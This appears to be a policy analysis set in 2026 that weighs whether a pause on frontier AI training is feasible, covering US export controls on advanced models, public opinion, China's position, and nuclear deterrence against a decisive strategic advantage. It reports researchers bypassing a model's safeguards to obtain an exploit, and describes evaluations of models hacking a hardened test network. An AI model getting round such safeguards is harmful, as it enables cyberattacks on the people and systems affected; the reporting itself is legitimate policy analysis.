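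The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, from both Anthropic and its competitors, could do the same. A senior administration official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Since the administration was already in court with Anthropic, some observers suspected that it had singled the company out, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes. A few weeks later, though, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

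Lutnick eased the order on June 26 by letting selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and withdrew it on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Also on June 30, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

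This is the clearest case of emergency power over frontier AI so far. The government used one letter, with no hearing or published rule, to remove a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Anthropic objected that the same standard, applied to all developers, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

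The order would still make a poor model for a pause, because it limited who could use two finished models but left Anthropic free to train the next one. The first exemptions went to American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and news reports in April had already described the National Security Agency as a user of an earlier Mythos model. Controls like these both reduce the danger from foreign hackers and protect the American lead, whereas a pause would make officials choose between those goals. A department spokesman named both in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), saying officials had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security".

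### The president and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump has described the danger differently from month to month. In February he said it was a company that tried to dictate terms to the armed forces. On September 14, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump dismissed fears that AI will destroy humanity as a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they do not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI has "bad elements" that need careful management, but that his government opposes "any form of robust regulation". He has become more willing to say that AI itself carries risks, but he still judges limits by their effect on the American lead.

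On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The members also include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, a critic of the calls for a slowdown (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them.

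The task force's name and Clayton's role suggest a security emergency, but forming a committee to write a report is an ordinary measure. An intelligence chief will probably define the problem in terms of foreign rivals more readily than a consumer regulator would. The task force has not securitized anything so far, though its report could include a securitizing move.

### What the public fears

Americans are worried about AI, but mostly not for the Pentagon's reasons. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 64 percent of adults, including majorities in both parties, said AI is developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. If many people shared Hegseth's fear of falling behind, the second number should be larger. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Scientists make this claim when they try to securitize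 AI on humanity's behalf, and many people seem to find it believable.

People believe a threat claim more readily than they accept exceptional measures. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may want better testing or fewer data centers and still oppose an enforced halt. Neither percentage shows how people would choose if they thought a pause would let China take the lead, which is how officials would describe the choice in a late pause.

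The midterm elections of November 2026 suggest that voters mostly treat AI as an ordinary political issue. The law firm WilmerHale found that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters also sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local measures that CNBC counted in ten states. Opponents complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but the newsletter Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races. Campaign groups that favor AI safety did well, so members of the new Congress have some reason to act on the issue.

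### Where AI policy is still ordinary

If officials believed that a Chinese lead threatened the nation's survival, they would be unlikely to sell China the means to achieve it. In May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip exports country by country, because it "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a 25 percent cut. Supporters also make a security argument for such sales, that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, but a government that takes a commission on exports is treating them largely as trade.

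The response to the Hugging Face break-in also relied on the usual remedies for a faulty product. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents. In November California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging inadequate safeguards. Competition law also still applies. In September chatbot subscribers sued the companies whose leaders had endorsed a slowdown, alleging an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks.

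Trump's executive order of June 2 also relies on cooperation. Developers may choose to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Members of Congress have since proposed stronger bills, which are going through the normal legislative process.

### How China describes frontier AI

Chinese leaders have called AI a security matter for years, usually without declaring an emergency. The State Council, China's cabinet, described AI as a new focus of international competition in its 2017 development plan and set the goal of leading the world by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks, and called for it to be safe, reliable and controllable. These leaders mostly treat AI as a risk to manage, with the state as what needs protecting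 and economic development as the main aim.

Chinese military writers hold views closer to Hegseth's. They expect "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI shapes commanders' decisions and how weapons operate, and the government's 2019 defense white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. Military planners who think this way have the same reason as the Pentagon to fear falling behind, though Chinese officials rarely describe a pause in public as a risk of falling behind.

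Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) suggests how some experts in China view an American proposal to pause. It links an earlier appeal by Anthropic, in June, to the company's planned stock market listing, and argues that a pause would protect Anthropic's position. It also mentions the Pentagon's May agreements, because AI development is harder for others to check once it moves onto classified networks. The study is not a statement by the Chinese government or armed forces, but Sacks and other American critics have expressed a similar suspicion.

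### Which parts of AI policy are securitized

| Area | Threat that officials name | Who has accepted it | Strongest measure | Securitized? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military use of AI | Falling behind rivals | Congress, through funding, and most large suppliers | Faster buying, waivers of internal rules | Partly: emergency language, mostly ordinary measures |
| Suppliers' limits on military use | A company that could constrain the armed forces | Two of three appeals judges; a district judge rejected it | Blacklisting of Anthropic | Yes, but contested |
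| Foreign access to models with strong hacking skills | Misuse by hostile intelligence services | Companies complied, and one of their customers sued | Export order of June 2026 | Yes, for 18 days |
| Training of more capable models | None that has led to limits | Much of the public fears AI itself | Voluntary testing before release | No |
| Chip sales, consumer harm, competition | Mixed, mostly economic | Not applicable | Licenses, subpoenas, lawsuits | Mostly not |

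The US government has declared no emergency over the training of more capable models, which is what a pause would apply to. Where it has used emergency powers, officials wanted either to get AI into the armed forces without conditions or to keep it away from foreigners. An official who thinks of AI in these terms could support tight controls on everyone else's models and still object to a halt in American training.

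This could change in early 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress and the Super Intelligence Force is due to report. Legislators who want binding limits on training could draw on widespread public worry, but they would still need the cooperation of defense and intelligence officials, who mostly worry about losing the AI lead. How much those officials worry depends on how decisive they think a lead could be.

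## What decisive strategic advantage means and what it would take

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, brought the term "decisive strategic advantage" into the AI debate with the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom used it to mean a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination, and asked whether one AI project, run by a government or a company, could get that far ahead of the rest.

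Later writers have had to say what such a leader could do to countries with nuclear weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a definition from a forthcoming paper by Coates, under which a state has decisive strategic advantage if it can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest add that the state must first bring the harm it expects from retaliation below a disastrous level. A state would not qualify if it could beat every rival this year but not in five years, or if it would win every battle but lose a major city to retaliation.

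Other accounts tie the advantage to overcoming nuclear deterrence. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale defines it as the ability to knock out all other nuclear arsenals at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage. Under this definition the advantage need not last, although a state that had disarmed its rivals could try to stop them from rearming. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. They think that if AI instead spread gradually through the economy, as the machines of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain such an advantage.

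A decisive strategic advantage depends more on the size of a country's lead than on reaching any particular level of AI. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the United States would not win supremacy just by reaching superintelligence a week before China. People disagree about how large the lead has to be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks a lead of months could be decisive if AI starts improving very quickly, and that the advantage would hold "even against nuclear deterrents".

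### Battlefield edges, monopolies and beliefs

A strong battlefield edge is much easier to get than decisive strategic advantage. In 1991 an American-led coalition defeated Iraq's army in a ground war of 100 hours, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with an enormous AI-driven lead in wealth and conventional forces could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* is skeptical that AI would bring even a large battlefield edge, because armies adapt to each other and would leave few easy victories for a perfect intelligence.

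A temporary monopoly can also fall short of a decisive strategic advantage. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet in June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin. The Americans responded mainly by flying in food and coal. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The United States had not threatened or fought a war to prevent that test, which was the only way it could have kept its monopoly.

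Governments also act on what they believe about an advantage, whether or not it exists. The defense analyst Karl Mueller argues in the RAND collection that fear of a disarming strike could provoke preventive action even if the strike is technically impossible. Patell and Guest point out that foreign leaders may be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get it, and whether the United States would use the advantage against their countries' survival. They might also expect to catch up later. A government can also overestimate its own lead and attack as a result.

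*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) studies how technological progress and beliefs about that progress together affect the risks countries will take with AI in nuclear forces. Beliefs can differ from actual progress for years. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that some senior American officials refused to believe the Soviet Union had tested its first nuclear weapon, even after American and British weather planes caught radioactive dust from the test on paper filters. An AI breakthrough in a data center would not leave that kind of physical evidence.

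### How well a first strike has to work

Nuclear retaliation is hard to escape. Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear warheads, about as many as France has had in recent years. If the attacker destroys 95 percent of them before launch, 15 remain. If missile defenses then stop 90 percent of those, 1.5 warheads still land on average.

Each of the original warheads has a 0.5 percent chance of getting through, which is 5 percent times 10 percent. If each one succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that at least one lands is:

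1 − (1 − 0.005)^300 ≈ 78 percent

To cut the chance of at least one of the 300 warheads landing to 1 percent, the attacker has to reduce each warhead's chance of getting through to about 0.003 percent, roughly 150 times lower than the original rate. If the defenses still stop 90 percent of the warheads launched, the first strike must have about a 90 percent chance of destroying all 300. Against a larger arsenal of 1,500 warheads, an attacker with the original success rates should expect seven or eight to land and has almost no chance of stopping them all.

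The weakest assumption in the calculation is that failures are independent. Missile defenses share radars and software, so one flaw might let every warhead through. A single missile submarine can carry dozens of warheads, and all of them survive if the attacker loses track of it. The table keeps the same success rates and changes only how the failures are linked.

| Assumption | Average number landing | Chance that at least one lands | Number landing if the attack fails |
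|---|---|---|---|
| Every warhead is independent | 1.5 | 78% | Usually 1 to 3 |
| The defenses work perfectly or not at all | 1.5 | 10% | About 15 |
| The first strike and the defenses each work perfectly or not at all | 1.5 | 0.5% | 300 |

Linked failures make a clean success more likely and a failure far worse. They also limit how far better equipment can reduce the risk. If there is a 2 percent chance that the rival has found and removed the malware the whole attack depends on, better interceptors will not bring the overall risk much below 2 percent.

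The answer also depends on how much damage a government would accept. Under independence, the chance that five or more warheads land is only about 2 percent, so a leader willing to lose four cities would see the original plan as a good bet. History suggests few leaders think this way. In the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the United States had many times more warheads than the Soviet Union, which had a few dozen missiles that could reach America from Soviet territory. President Kennedy still chose a naval blockade over an attack on Cuba, partly because nobody could rule out that some of those missiles would be fired.

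*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic. Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Lalwani argue that even a first strike that is 95 percent effective leaves the stakes unchanged. They also stress that nobody can rehearse a first strike on the real target. An attacker would need about 90,000 realistic tests in a row without a failure to show that a warhead has only a 0.003 percent chance of getting through.

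### Cyberattack on command systems

An attacker could block the order to launch nuclear weapons instead of destroying the weapons. Command bunkers may lie 700 meters underground, out of reach of most bombs, but the leaders in them communicate with the launchers over networks. According to interviewer Luisa Rodriguez's summary, Winter-Levy and Lalwani think blocking the order may be the most plausible way to prevent a nuclear response.

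To succeed, the attacker has to cut the rival's contact with its silos, missile trucks, bombers and submarines at the same moment, without being detected beforehand. Contact also has to stay cut until other weapons have destroyed the launchers, because a rival that regains it a day later can still retaliate.

Nuclear states prepared for the loss of their leaders long before AI. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on a launch order if the leadership was dead. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if the government no longer exists. A state that feared AI hackers could give more officers the authority to launch, or keep critical equipment off all networks. The American system for sending launch orders used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019, which were inconvenient for operators but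 made the system harder to hack.

These answers create new dangers. The more people who can launch without orders, the greater the risk that someone launches by mistake. A rival that finds malware in its command network may also assume that an attack has begun.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Silos do not move, and satellites have photographed them for decades. Submarines and missile trucks survive by hiding, so an attacker needs to find nearly all of them at once and keep track of them until its weapons arrive. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. In that time a truck moving at 40 kilometers an hour can travel 20 kilometers.

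AI might help locate nuclear forces by combining satellite images, sonar, intercepted signals and shipping records faster than human analysts can. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists this among the ways AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and adds that the mere impression of such a capability might be enough to do so. The worry predates today's models. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) cites earlier work by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on how better sensors and accuracy threaten nuclear forces, and by Austin Long and Brendan Green, who found that the United States had tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles better than most people thought.

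The rival can build more launchers and decoys, move them at random, jam satellites or keep its submarines in defended waters close to home. It can also launch its silo missiles as soon as it detects an incoming attack, which makes a false alarm far more dangerous. These measures take time. Navies expect a missile submarine to stay hidden for about 40 years. If AI made research on underwater sensors ten times faster, the submarine would face 40 years of sensor progress in four years, faster than its owner could replace it.

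### Missile defense

Missile defense is most useful to an attacker after a first strike, when only a few damaged and poorly coordinated forces are left to fire back, but it must still stop almost all of what they fire. The American system against long-range missiles had 44 interceptors in 2025, and by 2023 it had hit its target in a little over half of its tests, so the 90 percent in the calculation above is generous. If the operators fired four interceptors at each incoming warhead, they could engage 11 warheads, fewer than the 15 that survive in the example.

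Better AI could improve tracking and help interceptors tell warheads from decoys, which is hard because a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path in space, where there is no air to slow them. A rival can add balloons and warheads more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors. It can also avoid the defenses with low-flying cruise missiles or nuclear torpedoes. A defense against every kind of delivery would be a huge construction project, and rivals would see much of it by satellite years before it was ready.

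### New weapons and economic growth

Other scenarios depend on weapons that nobody has built yet. Patell and Guest mention "wonder weapons", and *Against racing to AGI* discusses small drones steered by AI, which might be able to hunt launchers in large numbers. A new weapon has to work without a full test against the rival's forces. The attacker also needs to produce it in quantity before the rival notices, copies it or finds a defense. A government that believed it was losing its nuclear forces might turn to other weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones, and an attacker that had defeated only its missiles would still be vulnerable.

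Dan Hendrycks and co-authors have compared a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But the conquistadors had tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox caused much of the death toll. The Aztecs also had no way to strike Spain. The comparison shows how lopsided a war between unequal societies can be, but it leaves out the threat of retaliation, which makes a decisive advantage over a nuclear state so hard to get.

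Economic growth is the slowest route. If two economies started out equal and AI let one grow by 30 percent a year while the other grew by 3 percent, the first would be about ten times as large after a decade. The richer country could pay for more of everything, including sensors and interceptors. But a much poorer country can still deter a richer one with nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, yet its small nuclear arsenal makes an invasion extremely risky. A poorer rival can also spend more of its income on nuclear forces, and it would have most of the decade to do so. Growth would matter more if it let the leader build new military systems faster than the rival could adapt.

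### Where skeptics and their critics disagree

Patell and Guest are unsure whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. They report that Coates concludes sole possession of powerful AI is unlikely to provide one, because too many technical conditions would have to hold at once. Fearon thinks AI will produce neither a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defense, because the tasks are too complex, realistic tests are impossible and the defender has many ways to respond. He worries more that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine social cohesion.

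The skeptics assume that a rival has time to respond. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that rivals have always had that time because military technology advanced slowly. It describes what might have happened if one side had fielded long-range missiles in the mid-1950s while the other still relied on bombers. AI that automated military research could put one side years or decades ahead before the other had rebuilt its forces. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects AI to make military research and production so much cheaper that a disarming strike could become realistic by the mid-2030s.

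Winter-Levy and Lalwani partly agree, saying that a very fast takeoff could open dangerous windows of vulnerability, though the leader would still face severe constraints. Much therefore depends on how quickly better research leads to deployed weapons. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic concerns software. Engineers still have to build satellites, test interceptors and install sensors on the seabed, and faster research shortens only part of that work. Pimpale's argument is stronger if AI also speeds up factories, but there is much less evidence for that.

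Jon Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, is skeptical for other reasons. He puts the chance of AI that exceeds people in every cognitive area at close to zero, and argues that judgment in war, including goals and values, will remain human. He also warns that defense contractors and procurement offices profit from the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory in the race. His suspicion of motives is reasonable, but an attacker only needs a machine that can find submarines or break into networks while people judge what to do with the results. Models have also improved a great deal in the year since he wrote, particularly at hacking.

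### Advantages that leave deterrence intact

A state can gain a great deal from AI without disarming its rivals. Winter-Levy himself says that nuclear deterrence does not rule out coercion. Leaders can credibly threaten nuclear war only when the stakes are extreme, which leaves a lot of room for lesser pressure. A state with much better cyber capabilities could read a rival's diplomatic messages, steal its weapon designs or threaten its ports and power grid. Patell and Guest also mention foreign influence operations.

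Some states already prepare for this kind of pressure. In February 2024, American agencies warned that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had gained lasting access to US critical infrastructure. That access could slow a mobilization or make a president hesitate to defend Taiwan, even though it would not stop American missiles. Intelligence can matter just as much. In the Second World War, Allied codebreakers read German naval messages, which helped convoys avoid submarines.

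These gains fall short of decisive strategic advantage. A target can repair its networks, retaliate in kind or find the intruders once they act. An attack on a power grid could also lead to nuclear war, and the US government said in 2018 that it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a significant non-nuclear attack on its infrastructure. A defense ministry might still value these gains enough to oppose a pause, especially if officials thought a rival was about to get them first.

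### How close present systems are

The clearest recent evidence concerns hacking. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack, designed by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest of these, Zero Energy, in every completed run and without human help.

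Security specialists had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, and nobody had deliberately added a vulnerability. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the last one, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

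The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. For military purposes, the missing defenders matter more than the missing safeguards, because a government could ask a developer for a version without safeguards. A nuclear power watches its command systems constantly and may treat an intrusion as an act of war, so an attacker would have to stay hidden for weeks or months.

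Even a perfect score in 12 runs is weak evidence of the reliability that a disarming strike needs. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, it is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent on that same network. Unlike the company network in the test, parts of nuclear command systems have no internet connection, use unusual equipment and rely on people who can act without a computer. Defenders can also use the same models to look for flaws in their own systems and fix them first.

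The British government still took the result seriously, as the title of NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) shows. A week earlier the agency had reported a marked rise since September in real attacks that used AI, but none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The OpenAI models did something harder than most of these attackers did, because they found their own way into a network that its designers had tried to secure.

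Current AI systems are much closer to giving a country a strong cyber advantage than a decisive strategic advantage. Finding submarines, building missile defenses and producing new weapons all depend on physical equipment that takes years to build, and there is little public evidence that AI has changed any of them. Hacking depends mostly on software, and models went from hacking a weakly defended network to hacking a hardened one in less than eight months. Officials who see that pace may want the next model before a rival has it, even if they never expect it to threaten anyone's nuclear forces.

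## The case that fear of a rival rules out a late pause

People who want the United States to keep building more capable AI usually give China as the reason. In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson describes an argument he often hears. According to this argument, America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't.

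This version only explains why a government would refuse to stop alone. In a late pause the rival would probably have promised to stop too, so the case against it also has to show that the promise is worth little. A fuller version has five steps:

1. A lead in AI may give whoever holds it a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The rival is close enough to get there first if the leader stops.
3. The rival would not stop, or would promise to stop and then cheat.
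4. Losing to the rival would be worse than the risk of carrying on.
5. So the leader should not pause.

A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States. Critics mostly accept that the conclusion follows from the premises, but they dispute the premises. The first premise, about a decisive advantage, is uncertain because nuclear weapons make such an advantage hard to get. But officials may refuse a pause if they think one is merely possible.

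### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the most ambitious version of this argument in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness", he argues that AI would transform factories as well as research. He thinks that once robots can do most physical work, the leading economy could grow by tens of percent a year and leave the others far behind within a decade. It could then build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science and that many frictions could slow this down, but writes that "no godlike advances are necessary for a decisive military advantage".

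His version relies on quantity, so it avoids some of the usual objections. A country with a hundred interceptors for every incoming warhead does not need each one to be very reliable. But the interceptors could still share flaws, and rivals could still see the build-up coming.

Aschenbrenner also wants the lead for the sake of safety. A country that is a year or two ahead can spend some of that time making its systems safe, which a lead of a month or two wouldn't allow. In his view, a government that cares about safety should therefore want to be far ahead before it slows down.

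### What defense officials have said

The Pentagon rejected a pause long before AI had much military value. In May 2023, two months after an open letter asked laboratories to stop for six months, its chief information officer, John Sherman, told an intelligence conference that a pause could cede AI hegemony to China or Russia. "I know some have advocated for taking a knee for six months," he said, and then answered, "No" (Demarest, *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*, C4ISRNET, 2023). In April 2025 Radha Plumb, who had run the Pentagon's office for AI adoption, warned that the United States might lose its technological superiority to China unless it sped up (*'All hands on deck' moment in the US-China AI race*, Defense One, 2025).

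Officials repeated the point when Dario Amodei and other AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026. Air Force secretary Troy Meink called AI a race that the United States cannot lose (Népszava 2026, *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, citing Politico). A week later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, responded to the calls by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Stanley had also told a Washington summit that US allies lack the resources to keep pace with the United States (TNW 2026, *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace*). If he is right, no ally could continue the race in its place if the United States paused.

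Stanley's phrase is a good objection to an American halt that nobody else joins. It does not apply to an agreement that binds both sides, since arms control treaties are a form of mutual restraint. An official could still think that the other side would cheat and make the agreement unilateral in practice, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

Stanley also had recent results to defend, while Sherman had nothing comparable in 2023. Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in May that two AI and data systems had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. He said the systems had cut target selection from days to seconds. These figures come from the head of the program and measure speed, so they do not show whether the targets were the right ones. A pause would leave both systems running, but commanders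 who have just seen such large gains will expect more from the next model.

### The plea to keep Mythos

Senior officials at the National Security Agency (NSA) made a similar argument about one model, Claude Mythos. After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, they argued that it would be far harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems without the model. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks. The NSA kept its access, and a senior official who had recently left the government said that shutting the model off would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament", according to a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*.

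This is a better argument than most of the public statements because it is about a specific tool and the work that would stop without it. But the NSA was defending a model it already used, and a pause would let it keep that model. To argue against a pause on this basis, officials also have to claim that a rival's next model could find holes that today's models can't. That is plausible if the rival keeps training, but if both sides stop, each keeps roughly the same tools for attack and defense.

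The episode also shows how quickly officials can come to depend on a model. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and within a few months the NSA had argued that it could not do without the model, even though another part of the same department had banned the company.

### A lead as a reason to talk

Anthropic argues that a large American lead would make agreement with China more likely. Its paper *2028* (May 2026) calls for tighter export controls on chips and for action against distillation. The company thinks these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that such a lead would offer the best prospects for productive engagement on safety. In a close race, it expects companies to skip safety testing and governments to avoid rules that might slow them down.

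Bessent, the Treasury secretary, made the same claim from experience. On May 14, during a summit in Beijing, he said that China wanted to discuss AI guardrails because the United States was ahead, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official quoted in the Times article, has a similar impression. He says the Chinese won't engage on nuclear arms control or missile defense but seem more interested in discussing AI, where they see a gap that may favor the United States.

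Still, a lead can make the weaker side want a deal and the stronger side want one less. The United States had its greatest nuclear advantage in the late 1940s and reached no agreement with the Soviet Union. The Beijing talks are also weak evidence about a pause, because the two governments planned a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting powerful models, which would not set either of them back in their own race. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, though that does not make the argument wrong.

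### How close China is

American officials disagree about the size of the US lead over China, and some have given several answers. In April 2026 Bessent put it at three to six months (Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*). In late May he said that China was "trailing substantially" (IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*). In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to an article posted by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026). The experts in the Times article estimated the lead at six months or less.

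Part of the confusion arises because the American lead is smaller in models than in chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, while the United States kept a large lead in total computing power. The released models are close, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that the performance gap between the two countries' systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months.

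The gap in chips is much larger. An analysis cited by Anthropic found that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Available estimates also indicate that the United States has more than ten times as many data centers as China, according to *The Race to What?* (2026) by Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education.

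Neither figure gives China's total computing power. The Huawei figure leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent abroad, so it overstates America's lead in the computing power companies can use. It also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves, which understates that lead. Counts of data centers vary with how each source defines one, and a small site counts as much as a huge one. Another study cited by Anthropic estimates that, if Washington tightened its controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

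A government that wanted to win a long race would prefer an advantage in chips, because computing power lets developers run more experiments as well as train larger models. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that China's large pool of researchers would not make up for its shortage of computing power, partly because algorithmic advances also require it. The project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios about advanced AI, also expects secrets to keep leaking in both directions. Such leaks are why the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other.

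### The missile gap

Ben Vagle's *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (2026) argues that people who expect a slowdown to let China win misread Beijing's capabilities, as Americans once misread Moscow's. In 1958 intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by 1962, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the danger of a "missile gap". In September 1961, with help from the first spy satellites, analysts concluded that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant the United States was ahead. It still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s, and the Soviet Union built a large force of its own.

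The comparison works well for chips but less well for models. Analysts in 1958 had to guess how many missiles the Soviets had, but anyone can download many of the best Chinese models and test them. American officials also now believe they are ahead and worry about how long that will last. A better parallel may be how officials arrived at their estimates. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest figures for Soviet ones.

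In *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (2026), the security researcher Jackie Singh makes a similar complaint about AI, arguing that nobody outside the laboratories can measure who is winning, so the numbers come from people who profit from them. This is too strong for released models, which independent groups compare regularly, but fair for the unreleased ones that would matter most in a late pause. Profit is not the only motive. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the chip export controls of 2022 partly to a small group of officials that included Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford.

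Even a correct estimate would not show how much a lead is worth. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country would lead in, by how much and for how long, and points out that a better model alone does not produce drones. Somebody has to mine the minerals, build the factories and train the units that use the drones, and China is strong in manufacturing.

China's strategy may depend on applying AI quickly rather than having the most advanced models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to accept models one or two years behind America's and put them into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also finds that industry constraints and Beijing's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. A defense official could conclude that China is less likely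 to reach a decisive threshold first, but also that a pause on training would give up America's main strength and leave China's intact.

### Whether China would stop

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal, but some Chinese officials have privately discussed forms of AI arms control, according to the Times article. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that the two countries do face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing whatever the other does, although both might be better off if neither raced. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, and says people who work on nuclear security find that idea hard to accept.

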